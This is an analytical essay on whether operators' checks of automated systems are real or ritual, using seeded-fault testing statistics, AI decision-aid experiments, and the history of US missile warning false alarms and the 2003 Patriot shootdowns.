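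Comparing logs with door records works because the operator doesn't write the door records, but it catches only people who stayed away. Someone who walks through every room without paying attention will still have perfect door records. A simulator's log of which switches a trainee pressed has the same limitation. To find out whether an operator was paying attention, somebody has to put something in the room that the operator ought to notice.

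### Exercises that nobody fails

A 100% pass rate can mean that the people are good or that the exercise is easy. Casner's 18 pilots had a perfect record on the familiar emergencies, so nobody could have used those results to predict which of them would cope with the unfamiliar ones. Working airline pilots also have to pass regular checks, yet the Flight Safety Foundation's 30 pilots fell short of the certificate standard.

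Employers and examiners have understandable reasons to pass everyone. An employer that fails an operator has to pay for more training and find someone to cover his shifts. The examiner may be a colleague who will work beside him next week. Instructors also commonly let a trainee repeat an exercise until he gets it right. This is good teaching, but a final grade of "satisfactory" is then weak evidence of how he did on the first attempt, which is the only one he gets in an emergency. An employer could allow repetition but also record the first score.

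A high pass rate can reflect real skill, since employers select and train operators carefully. One way to check is to give the exercise to people who should not pass it yet, such as trainees halfway through their course. If they do about as well as qualified operators, the exercise is too easy or measures the wrong thing.

An employer can learn much more from an exercise that staff can fail than from a list of signatures, which shows only that everyone attended. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids with deliberate errors and hazards, hospital staff identified or avoided a median of six out of eight items. 55% noticed that the patient had a documented allergy to the drug, and 60% noticed that the name on the wristband didn't match the medical record. Physicians were more likely to find the allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking the expiry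 date. Even though the exercise was about drug safety, the median participant completed only one of the seven steps of a proper double check. A hospital can use these results to decide what to teach, for instance by training physicians to look at expiry dates.

### Practice that carried over to a new problem

Required practice doesn't have to become a ritual. In the best experiment on the subject, Dutch researchers trained two groups of ten airline pilots for the same length of time on the same kinds of failure, and varied only how predictable the training was.

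The pilots flew a simulator of a light aircraft with two propellers, a type most of them did not know well. When one engine fails on such an aircraft, the other pulls it to one side. The pilot can counter this with the rudder and the other control surfaces, but these become less effective as the aircraft slows. Each pilot practised 14 short runs with an engine or rudder failure, about half an hour of flying in total.

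Pilots in the predictable group knew in advance what would fail and how to respond, and they finished with one kind of failure before starting the next. Pilots in the varied group faced a mix of failures, and the timing and wind changed from run to run. Before the first of every two runs, they heard only that something would go wrong, and they got the explanation before the second.

In the main test, which came as a surprise, one engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both failures separately but had never had to land with both at once. To keep the aircraft controllable, they had to keep their speed up or use little power.

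| | Varied training | Predictable training |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine as control became marginal | 19% | 56% |

This is a large difference for half an hour of training, and two control tests help to explain it. The groups performed about equally well on a precise crosswind landing, so the varied group had not simply become better at handling the aircraft. Both groups also took about the same time to recognise an unrelated fault, in which the airspeed indicator gradually went wrong. The varied training apparently taught pilots how engine power, speed and control are related, rather than making them better at surprises in general. An employer would therefore have to vary the exercises for each important kind of problem.

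The pilots with varied training generally took longer to identify the failures during practice. An instructor who watched only the practice runs might have concluded that predictable training worked better. Smooth performance in an exercise can mean that people know what is coming, so it is a poor basis for rewards.

The true size of the effect is uncertain because the study had 20 pilots, mostly from one airline. The researchers assigned pilots to groups at random but then moved three to keep the groups balanced. They tested everyone on the same day, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would last six months. Still, it supports the view that Casner's pilots struggled partly because of how they had trained, not just because unfamiliar emergencies are hard.

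### Judging before the machine's answer appears

In a primed check, operators see the machine's conclusion before they assess the evidence. They then only have to decide whether the conclusion looks acceptable, rather than what the evidence means, and they will naturally look first at the evidence that supports it. Re-derivation by hand is meant to avoid this by having operators work out an assessment from the underlying data without using the machine's conclusion.

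Order also determines whether anyone can measure the operator's contribution. Suppose a machine classifies 1,000 cases as real events or false alarms and gets 990 right. An operator who approves everything without looking will also get 990 right. A conscientious operator who judges each case without the machine's help might get 950 right, so ranking the two by accuracy would favor the one who didn't look at the cases.

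The conscientious operator is useful in the ten cases that the machine got wrong. If his mistakes are independent of the machine's, he will disagree with it in nine or ten of those cases, but also in about 50 cases where the machine was right. Someone will then have to resolve nearly 60 disagreements, and the machine will be wrong in about one in six. But difficult cases are likely to mislead both, so he would catch fewer of the machine's errors than this.

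Experiments with AI decision aids have given mixed support for having people answer before they see the AI's advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported an experiment in which 199 people made decisions with advice from an AI. Some saw the advice and an explanation of it immediately. Others used designs that made it harder to accept the advice without thinking, for example by asking them to decide first or making them wait. They relied less on wrong advice, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance the most. The overall result combines several designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of answering first.

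In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested whether the timing of AI advice mattered when 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays for abnormalities. The AI's findings either were on the screen from the start or appeared only after the radiologist had recorded a provisional answer. Radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Answering first seems to have made them stick to their own views without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

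Writing down a provisional answer did not slow the radiologists, which surprised the researchers. The radiologists had to read the X-ray anyway, so writing down an answer was little extra work. A required step adds more time when the person would otherwise have done much less work. In Westbrook's simulation, an independent check added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

For live decisions, the case for hiding the machine's answer depends on how well the operator performs alone, how often the machine errs and how much time there is to settle disagreements. The case is much stronger in practice sessions, where a wrong answer harms nobody and an operator who has seen the machine's answer gets less practice at finding it.

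### A test with seeded faults

A seeded fault is an error deliberately placed in an exercise to see whether the operator finds it, such as a sensor record with the wrong time or a wrong conclusion from the machine. The exercise can serve both as practice and as a test of whether earlier practice has worked.

The examiner could run each case in two steps. The operator first records a judgement from the data alone, then sees the machine's answer, which is sometimes wrong, and decides whether to change his own. This separates operators who could not find the fault from those who found it but then accepted the machine's wrong answer. The life support experiment could not fully separate these two groups.

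| Sign of real practice | Sign of ritual |
|---|---|
| The operator commits to a judgement before seeing the machine's answer | The operator approves an answer already on the screen |
| The cases vary, and operators can't tell in advance which have faults | The same few cases come round each year |
| An examiner scores the first attempt against a known answer | An instructor records that the exercise took place |
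| Some people fail and get more practice | Everyone passes, or repeats the exercise until he does |

Each of these signs means that an operator who lacked the skill, or wasn't thinking, would get a visibly worse result. If he could get the same result without thinking, the exercise may still help him, but nobody can tell from the record.

The number of faults matters more than one might expect. Suppose that a competent crew finds 90% of faults and a weak crew finds 70%, and that the examiner seeds 20 faults and sets the pass mark at 18. If p is the crew's true rate of finding faults, and every fault is equally hard and independent of the others, its chance of passing is

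P(pass) = C(20,18)·p¹⁸·(1 − p)² + C(20,19)·p¹⁹·(1 − p) + p²⁰

There are C(20,18) = 190 ways to choose which 18 of the 20 faults the crew finds, and C(20,19) = 20 ways to choose which 19. For the competent crew, the three terms are 0.285, 0.270 and 0.122, which add up to about 68%. For the weak crew, they add up to about 4%.

| Pass mark | Crews that find 90% of faults | Crews that find 70% of faults |
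|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 59% pass | 17% pass |
| 17 of 20 | 87% pass | 11% pass |
| 18 of 20 | 68% pass | 4% pass |
| 41 of 50 | 98% pass | 4% pass |

Requiring a perfect score on five faults fails about two competent crews in five and passes one weak crew in six. If half of all crews were competent and half were weak, 22% of those that passed would be weak, compared with 5% under a pass mark of 18 out of 20. If crews could take the test three times, with new faults each time, a weak crew's chance of passing at least once would rise to 42% on the five-fault test and about 10% on the 20-fault test.

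Even the 20-fault test fails nearly a third of competent crews. If an employer took every crew that failed off duty, it would soon face pressure to make the test easier. It could lower the pass mark to 17 and accept more weak crews, or it could use more faults in the test. Or it could treat a first failure as a reason for more practice and another test, rather than as proof of incompetence.

Some real faults are harder to catch than others, and one misunderstanding can make a crew miss several at once. Twenty faults of the same kind may therefore give little more information than five, so the examiner has to spread the faults across the important kinds of error.

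A crew could also find every fault by reporting one in every case. The test therefore also needs sound cases and a limit on false alarms. If a crew found 19 of 20 faults but reported faults in 30 of 60 sound cases, its high score would mostly reflect a tendency to report faults whether or not they existed.

### What the testing costs, and how people could game it

A test that mixes 20 faults with 60 sound cases would take a crew more than 13 hours at ten minutes per case. With 50 faults and 150 sound cases, it would take over 33 hours. An employer could spread the smaller test over a year at about seven cases a month, which would also give the crew regular practice. But the crew's skill might change during the year, and its score would then average good and bad months.

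Testing with a more realistic proportion of faults would take far longer. If one case in 100 had a fault, a crew would need to work through 2,000 cases to meet 20 faults. Examiners therefore have to use more faults than real work contains, so crews will look harder than they normally do. A good result shows only that a crew can find faults when it expects some.

Seeding faults into live work would measure ordinary attention better, but an operator might act on a false case or dismiss a real one as another test. Where either mistake could be disastrous, examiners should probably use only recorded data on a separate system and vary the time of the test without warning.

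People who know the work well also have to write the cases, and each case loses value once crews have talked about it. Full simulators add to the expense. John Hansman of MIT said in Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) that realistic simulator studies are so costly and difficult that researchers often use few pilots. Tests that need only recorded data on a screen should be much cheaper.

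Crews can game such a test by passing on the answers or learning the examiner's favourite faults. Managers can game it by choosing easy faults, sending their best people, or leaving out bad first attempts. An outside examiner who picks both the cases and the crews would prevent much of this. A large stock of cases would too, though it is expensive to build.

An operator who could lose his licence over a test score has more reason to cheat than one who would only get extra practice. But if nothing depends on the score, people may not try. An employer could start by using the results to judge its training rather than its staff. If ten crews each face five different faults, five results are too few to show whether a particular crew is weak, but all 50 are enough to tell whether crews find closer to 90% or 70% of faults on average. The test would take each crew only a few hours, and no individual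 would have much to gain by cheating.

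## What missile warning crews could work out by hand

Missile warning crews judge data on a screen, so an examiner could test them cheaply with recorded cases. A rule could also require crews to work out the machine's assessments again by hand. Whether this would help depends on what data the crews receive and which mistakes they could find in that data.

### What reaches the crew

American early warning satellites detect the heat of burning missile motors. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron in Colorado operates the satellites and reports launches around the world, most of which don't threaten Americans. Its commander put the 2020 total at about 1,000 missiles, according to C4ISRNET's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021).

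Before anyone looks at a screen, software has to pick out a launch from a background that includes sunlight and auroras, and compare its infrared signature with those of known missiles. Messages may also travel from the sensors by two routes, a fast one and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and software deletes the second copy. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes these steps from a 2011 instruction by US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces. The command released the instruction with some passages blacked out, and may since have replaced it. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of false reports but cannot eliminate them.

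A sound then alerts the crew that something looks like a missile. An operator checks its trajectory and profile, a second experienced operator confirms the result, and the crew passes the warning on. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*, a sergeant describes this process in April 2024, when Iran fired about 300 missiles and drones at Israel. Two junior members called out what they saw, and the crew chiefs shouted back replies such as "I agree with that, we're good to go." This sounds more like the primed checks in the Sydney hospital than an independent check, because the second person hears the first person's conclusion. But the magazine's description is too brief to be sure, and quick agreement may be the best anyone can do in a barrage.

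The squadron has to judge whether the object is a missile, what kind it is, where it came from and who is in danger. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian defence command, not the squadron, assesses whether North America is under attack. The commander's staff also have data from ground radars. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022) states that the satellites' output alone can't give unambiguous strategic warning, which is why the system uses a second kind of sensor for confirmation. The U.S. Space Forces – Space's *Missile Warning Center* page describes a centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, that combines satellite and radar data.

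Crews work to different standards depending on who is at risk. When short-range missiles threaten troops abroad, Strategic Command instructs crews to put speed first and accept more false reports, since a needless run to a bunker does little harm. In January 2020, Iranian missiles aimed at American troops in Iraq were in the air for about six minutes, and the squadron issued its warning within half the time the rules allowed. Warning of a nuclear attack on the United States is supposed to be unambiguous, because a false warning could be catastrophic.

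### How crews train, and what is known about AI

The squadron must continuously train and evaluate its crews, and a separate detachment provides their qualification training. Captain Olivia Lane, a missile warning officer, said in *Seconds Matter*, an official Space Force profile (Ayre, 2026), that crews train for the most difficult circumstances they could meet and that evaluators test them on these. After the April 2024 attack, the squadrons built simulations based on it, and a new rotation system gave crews set periods for training.

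Iran attacked again that October with about 200 ballistic missiles. A major at the centre that passes warnings to troops said the work was by then "almost rote for us", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’*. He meant this as praise, and routine probably does help crews report real missiles quickly. But the accounts of the two attacks describe no exercise in which the missiles on the screen weren't real. Ayre credits Lane's team with cutting processing times by more than 38%, but gives no figure for accuracy. The first attack also included many drones and cruise missiles and the second hardly any, so some of the improvement may have come from an easier mix of targets.

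Official statements about AI in this field mostly concern policy. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to speed up decisions but that people would keep the authority to make them. Congress had already declared in its defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that a nuclear strike requires positive human action. Neither statement shows whether AI helps to identify missiles. The magazine attributes part of the October improvement to software updates that presented data better, but neither it nor Ayre mentions AI.

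In 2020, Vincent Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, named early warning as one of the areas of nuclear forces where machine learning could be useful. This is plausible, because machine learning is good at tasks like comparing a new infrared signature with thousands of old ones. But their assessment is not evidence of what the military has installed. If a learned classifier did sort the detections, a crew could not follow written rules to retrace how it reached a result, and could only check whether the result fitted the object's movements.

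### Exercise data that looked real

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of the incident, written for President Carter. Brown wrote that NORAD staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false and correctly began to alert other commands. Some sensor data also went directly to the Pentagon's command centre and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Officers there noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack. A conference of senior officers judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began.

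GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that data from a test scenario had entered the computers that processed live warnings. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the familiar version, in which a technician inserted a training tape by mistake. The official inquiry was less certain. Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, wrote that months of testing had failed to reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

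Recalculating the attack from the display would not have exposed this error. Someone had written the scenario to resemble a Soviet attack, so its launch areas, headings and times presumably made sense. A crew that recalculated them would have reached the same conclusion as the computer and probably felt surer of it. The officers found the error by checking whether the sensors had detected anything, which took very little calculation.

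### A component that inserted the number 2

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC showed two missiles launched from submarines towards the United States. The number soon jumped to 200. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, where nobody had any sign of a launch. SAC still sent its bomber crews to start their engines, because they would have had very little time to escape a real attack. The Pentagon's display stayed clear for 12 minutes, then showed 200 missiles. Shortly afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all supposedly landed already, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

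Hart and Goldwater investigated the incident for the Senate Armed Services Committee and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes. They could tell because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different things.

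A failed 46-cent circuit in equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages caused the false warning. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screen stayed clear because it received its data by another route, and the staff there could not see what they were sending.

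A crew could have detected this fault, at least in part, from the display alone, by checking whether its numbers were consistent over time. An intercontinental missile took about half an hour to arrive, and 220 of them could hardly have landed unnoticed. This method can expose a fault that scrambles the numbers, although checking the sensors was quicker and more conclusive.

NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warnings came back. A software change meant to catch them didn't work, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Afterwards, NORAD replaced the test message with one that contained no missile counts and installed a display of its outgoing messages. Under most conditions, SAC required its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also ordered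 commanders not to move forces in response to computer-generated threat data unless the sensors confirmed it.

People who studied these alarms disagreed about how dangerous they were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June incidents had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war, because trained people had corrected the machines. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) includes the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or relations had been more tense. Sagan's point is hard to dismiss, because sensors detecting a real launch during a false alarm would have appeared to confirm the alarm.

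### When asking the sensors isn't enough

A sensor site can also be the source of the error. In March 1980, engineers were testing a new radar on the west coast with simulated targets when the system matched one of them to a real object. NORAD convened a conference one minute later, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). A crew that phones a radar site therefore has to ask both what the site is detecting and whether it is running a test. In 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. If a crew had phoned the operators there, they could truthfully have confirmed that they were detecting something.

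In other cases the object is real and the crew needs to know where it is going. Hart and Goldwater counted four conferences between October 1979 and June 1980 at the second of three alarm levels, which brought in senior officers. Two concerned the false data of November and June. Another began when a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a launch. The fourth followed a Soviet training exercise in which a submarine force fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands. Odom (1980) reported the next day, in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, that one missile's possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Working out that missile's path was the useful check, because checking the sensor data would only have confirmed that the launch was real.

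In the most famous false alarm, the sensor itself was wrong. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched several Minuteman missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer near Moscow, received multiple warnings, according to UPI (2019), and judged them false. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more missiles and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. If that was his reasoning, he compared the report with what he knew about nuclear war and didn't recalculate anything.

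Petrov's reasons are known largely from interviews he gave years later, and memories of such nights can be unreliable. In his memoirs, the former CIA director Robert Gates described how Carter's national security adviser was told by phone at 3 a.m. that 2,200 missiles were on their way. The National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts that day's alarm shortly before 9 a.m. A 3 a.m. call would better fit the alarm of 3 June 1980.

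### An example with four positions

A crew could work out several things by hand if it had the positions and times behind the machine's conclusion.

| What the crew works out | What it needs | Errors it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Launch area | The first few positions and a map | Wrong coordinates |
| Heading | At least two positions with times | A warning sent to the wrong place |
| Number of objects | The separate reports, before software merges them | One missile counted twice |
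| Consistency over time | A series of reports | Counts that jump, or missiles that land too soon |

A missile warning crew could not repeat by hand the raw signal processing, in which software turns measurements of infrared light or radar echoes into positions. There is far too much data, and the calculations depend on the sensor's exact direction and calibration. If the software gets the positions wrong, the crew's hand calculations start from the same errors as the automated ones.

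Suppose that a radar reports these positions for one missile, measured from the point where it first saw it. All the numbers are invented.

| Seconds | Kilometres east | Kilometres north |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 30 | 52 |
| 40 | 60 | 104 |
| 60 | 90 | 156 |

The machine gives the heading as 60 degrees, roughly east-north-east. An operator who hasn't seen this answer plots the points and finds that they lie on a straight line. The missile covers about 60 km every 20 seconds, or 3 km per second, which is steady and plausible. To get the heading, he divides the distance east by the distance north:

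tan(heading) = 30 / 52, so the heading ≈ 30 degrees

The machine had swapped east and north. After 1,000 km, the path it gave would be more than 500 km from the correct one, so the warning would have gone to the wrong people.

The positions won't be exact in practice. If each could be wrong by 5 km in any direction, a heading based on the first and last points, which are 180 km apart, could be off by about 3 degrees. The operator should therefore ignore a disagreement of 2 degrees and question one of 30. Crews would need to practise telling the two apart, since others would soon ignore an operator who challenged every small difference.

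If the same four positions came from an exercise file that had leaked into the live system, the operator would again get 30 degrees and would correct the heading of a missile that didn't exist.

### How much a competent check could help

The two versions of the example correspond to two terms in a simple formula. Let d be the chance that the data shared by the machine and the crew are false. Let a be the chance that the machine processes true data wrongly, and m the chance that the crew misses such an error. The chance that the assessment is still wrong after the crew has checked it is

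Residual error = d + (1 − d)·a·m

Suppose d is 1% and a is 4%. These figures are invented and probably far too high for a working system. If the check is a ritual, the crew misses every processing error, so m is 1 and the residual error is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04, or about 5.0%. If a competent crew misses one processing error in five, m is 0.2 and the residual error is about 1.8%. Even a perfect crew can't get below 1%, because it uses the same false data as the machine.

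If phoning the sensor sites exposes nine out of ten cases of false data, d falls to 0.1% in the first term and the results change as follows.

| | Without asking the sensors | After asking the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Ritual check (m = 1) | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| Competent check (m = 0.2) | 1.8% | 0.9% |

Competent calculation helps more than the phone call in this example because the assumed rate of processing errors is four times that of false data. The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, however, did not come from errors in processing real sensor data. If those cases are typical, a warning centre should improve its direct contact with the sensors before it spends much time on arithmetic. But two famous failures don't show how often each kind of error occurs, and a processing error that misplaced a single missile in a foreign war might never have become public.

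The formula also omits errors the crew introduces. If the crew's answer replaced the machine's, and the crew overturned one correct assessment in 25, this would add about 3.8 percentage points of error, raising the competent crew's total from 1.8% to 5.6%, which is worse than the ritual. With these numbers, the break-even point is about one wrong reversal in 30. A disagreement should therefore lead to a phone call or a second look, and the crew's answer should not automatically prevail.

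### The Patriot crews of 2003

The nearest military evidence on what happens when m is close to 1 comes from Patriot, an American air defence system that can identify and engage targets almost automatically. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. In both cases the system had misclassified the aircraft as a missile.

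The British inquiry into the shooting down of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The soldiers had completed their training, but it had focused on recognising generic threats and had covered false alarms and the conditions they were likely to meet in Iraq much less. Training was one of several causes. The system's criteria for identifying a missile were too broad, and the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly probably wasn't working.

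John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for decades and helped the Army study the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he criticised training that consisted largely of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". In the formula's terms, the crew had hardly reduced the error.

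The Army tried to make the training more demanding after 2003. Hawley says the improvements were hard to sustain, partly because expertise takes years to build and the Army keeps moving soldiers to other jobs. A re-derivation rule for warning crews could have the same problem, because their members also rotate. The sergeant who described the April 2024 attack was working with a newly formed crew whose members were still getting to know one another.

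Hawley's account is expert judgement, and nobody can rerun the shootdowns with a better-trained crew to test it. The jobs also differ, since Patriot crews fire weapons and warning crews report to people who have other information. The comparison is still useful because the Patriot crews had met the Army's requirements and could have shown complete training records.

### During an alert

Requiring crews to finish a hand calculation before sending a warning would be dangerous. The missiles Iran fired in January 2020 would have landed before an operator finished a ten-minute check, and a president might have only minutes to decide whether to launch. When troops are under attack, the crew should send the warning first and correct it later.

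Some checks are quick enough to do while the rest of the crew carries on reporting. One person could ask the sensor sites what they are tracking and whether they are running a test, while another roughly plots the heading. SAC's 1980 instruction to its duty officer was already a rule of this kind. It required comparison rather than calculation, and applied specifically to alerting the bombers.

Too much doubt is also a risk. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the controllers who handled the false data so well in June 1980 could have dealt with a real attack that began with similar false data. Brown assured Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one. A crew that had spent years finding errors in exercises might be slower to believe a true warning, so its exercises also need to include many simulated attacks in which the warning is correct.

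### On every routine launch

Crews could instead work through each launch by hand afterwards, when nobody is waiting for the answer. At 1,000 missiles a year and ten minutes for each, this would take less than half an hour a day, shared among all the crews. It would give them a better supply of real practice cases with known answers than most jobs offer, because later information about where the missile landed would often show which answers were right.

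The work would arrive unevenly, and the October 2024 attack alone would have produced more than 33 hours of calculations. Requiring a check on every event would also tempt operators to save time by copying the machine's heading instead of calculating their own, since the machine is nearly always right. Warning staff already had a heavy load of routine work in the first half of 1980, when the command posts held about 12 conferences a day on events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous. In November 1979, after the first big false alarm, State Department adviser Marshall Shulman (1979) complained of "complacency" about handling false alerts.

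A small random sample would probably work better. Each week, a supervisor could pick two or three recorded launches at random, remove the machine's conclusion and give them to operators who had not been on duty at the time. This would provide the frequent practice that cognitive skill seems to need, without reducing the calculation to paperwork. However, routine launches would rarely contain a serious fault, so they would teach crews little about how to recognize one.

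### Only in exercises

Exercises can include faults that don't occur in ordinary work. An examiner could plant faults such as swapped coordinates, a missile counted twice or a message with random digits. The examiner could also present a perfectly consistent attack that no sensor had detected. A crew that calculated every heading correctly but never checked whether any sensor had detected the attack would rightly fail that case. Without such a case, practice in recalculating by hand could train crews to trust any data that are consistent.

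The alarm of November 1979 also showed that exercises can be risky. The more realistic the false data, the more harm they can do if they reach a live display. NORAD responded by building a separate test centre, which GAO said cost $16 million. Examiners would also need a separate system, and crews would need to know for certain which system they were using.

### Whether to make it a rule

The best argument for requiring manual practice is that warning crews otherwise mostly practise reporting real missiles quickly. Their simulations seem to have made them better at this. But in the alarms of 1979 and 1980, crews had to recognise that nothing had been launched, which they can't learn from playbacks of real attacks. A rule would also protect manual practice when staff are short or commanders care more about processing times.

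The time required is manageable if the rule covers exercises and a sample of past launches. False confidence is a more serious objection. A general who hears that the crew has worked out the attack by hand may count this as a second piece of evidence, although the crew and the machine used the same data. The crew should therefore report the source of its data with its answer, and say whether it has spoken to the sensor sites.

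Nobody can test the rule against the event that matters most, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack on the United States. Crews might become very good at handling launches in the Middle East and solving examiners' problems without being better prepared for a large attack while communications are damaged. Practice on varied faults makes this less likely, but no experiment could rule it out.

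Secrecy makes all of this harder for outsiders to judge. The Space Force would not tell C4ISRNET how long its warning took in January 2020, because an enemy could use the answer. It would have even better reasons to hide which faults its crews miss. If the same command set and graded the exercises and kept the results secret, the public, and perhaps Congress, could not tell whether the practice kept crews competent or merely met the requirement. But secrecy need not exclude every outsider, since GAO's auditors reviewed NORAD's documents in 1981 and published what had gone wrong. Auditors with security clearances could choose the cases, watch the first attempts and give Congress the scores in private.
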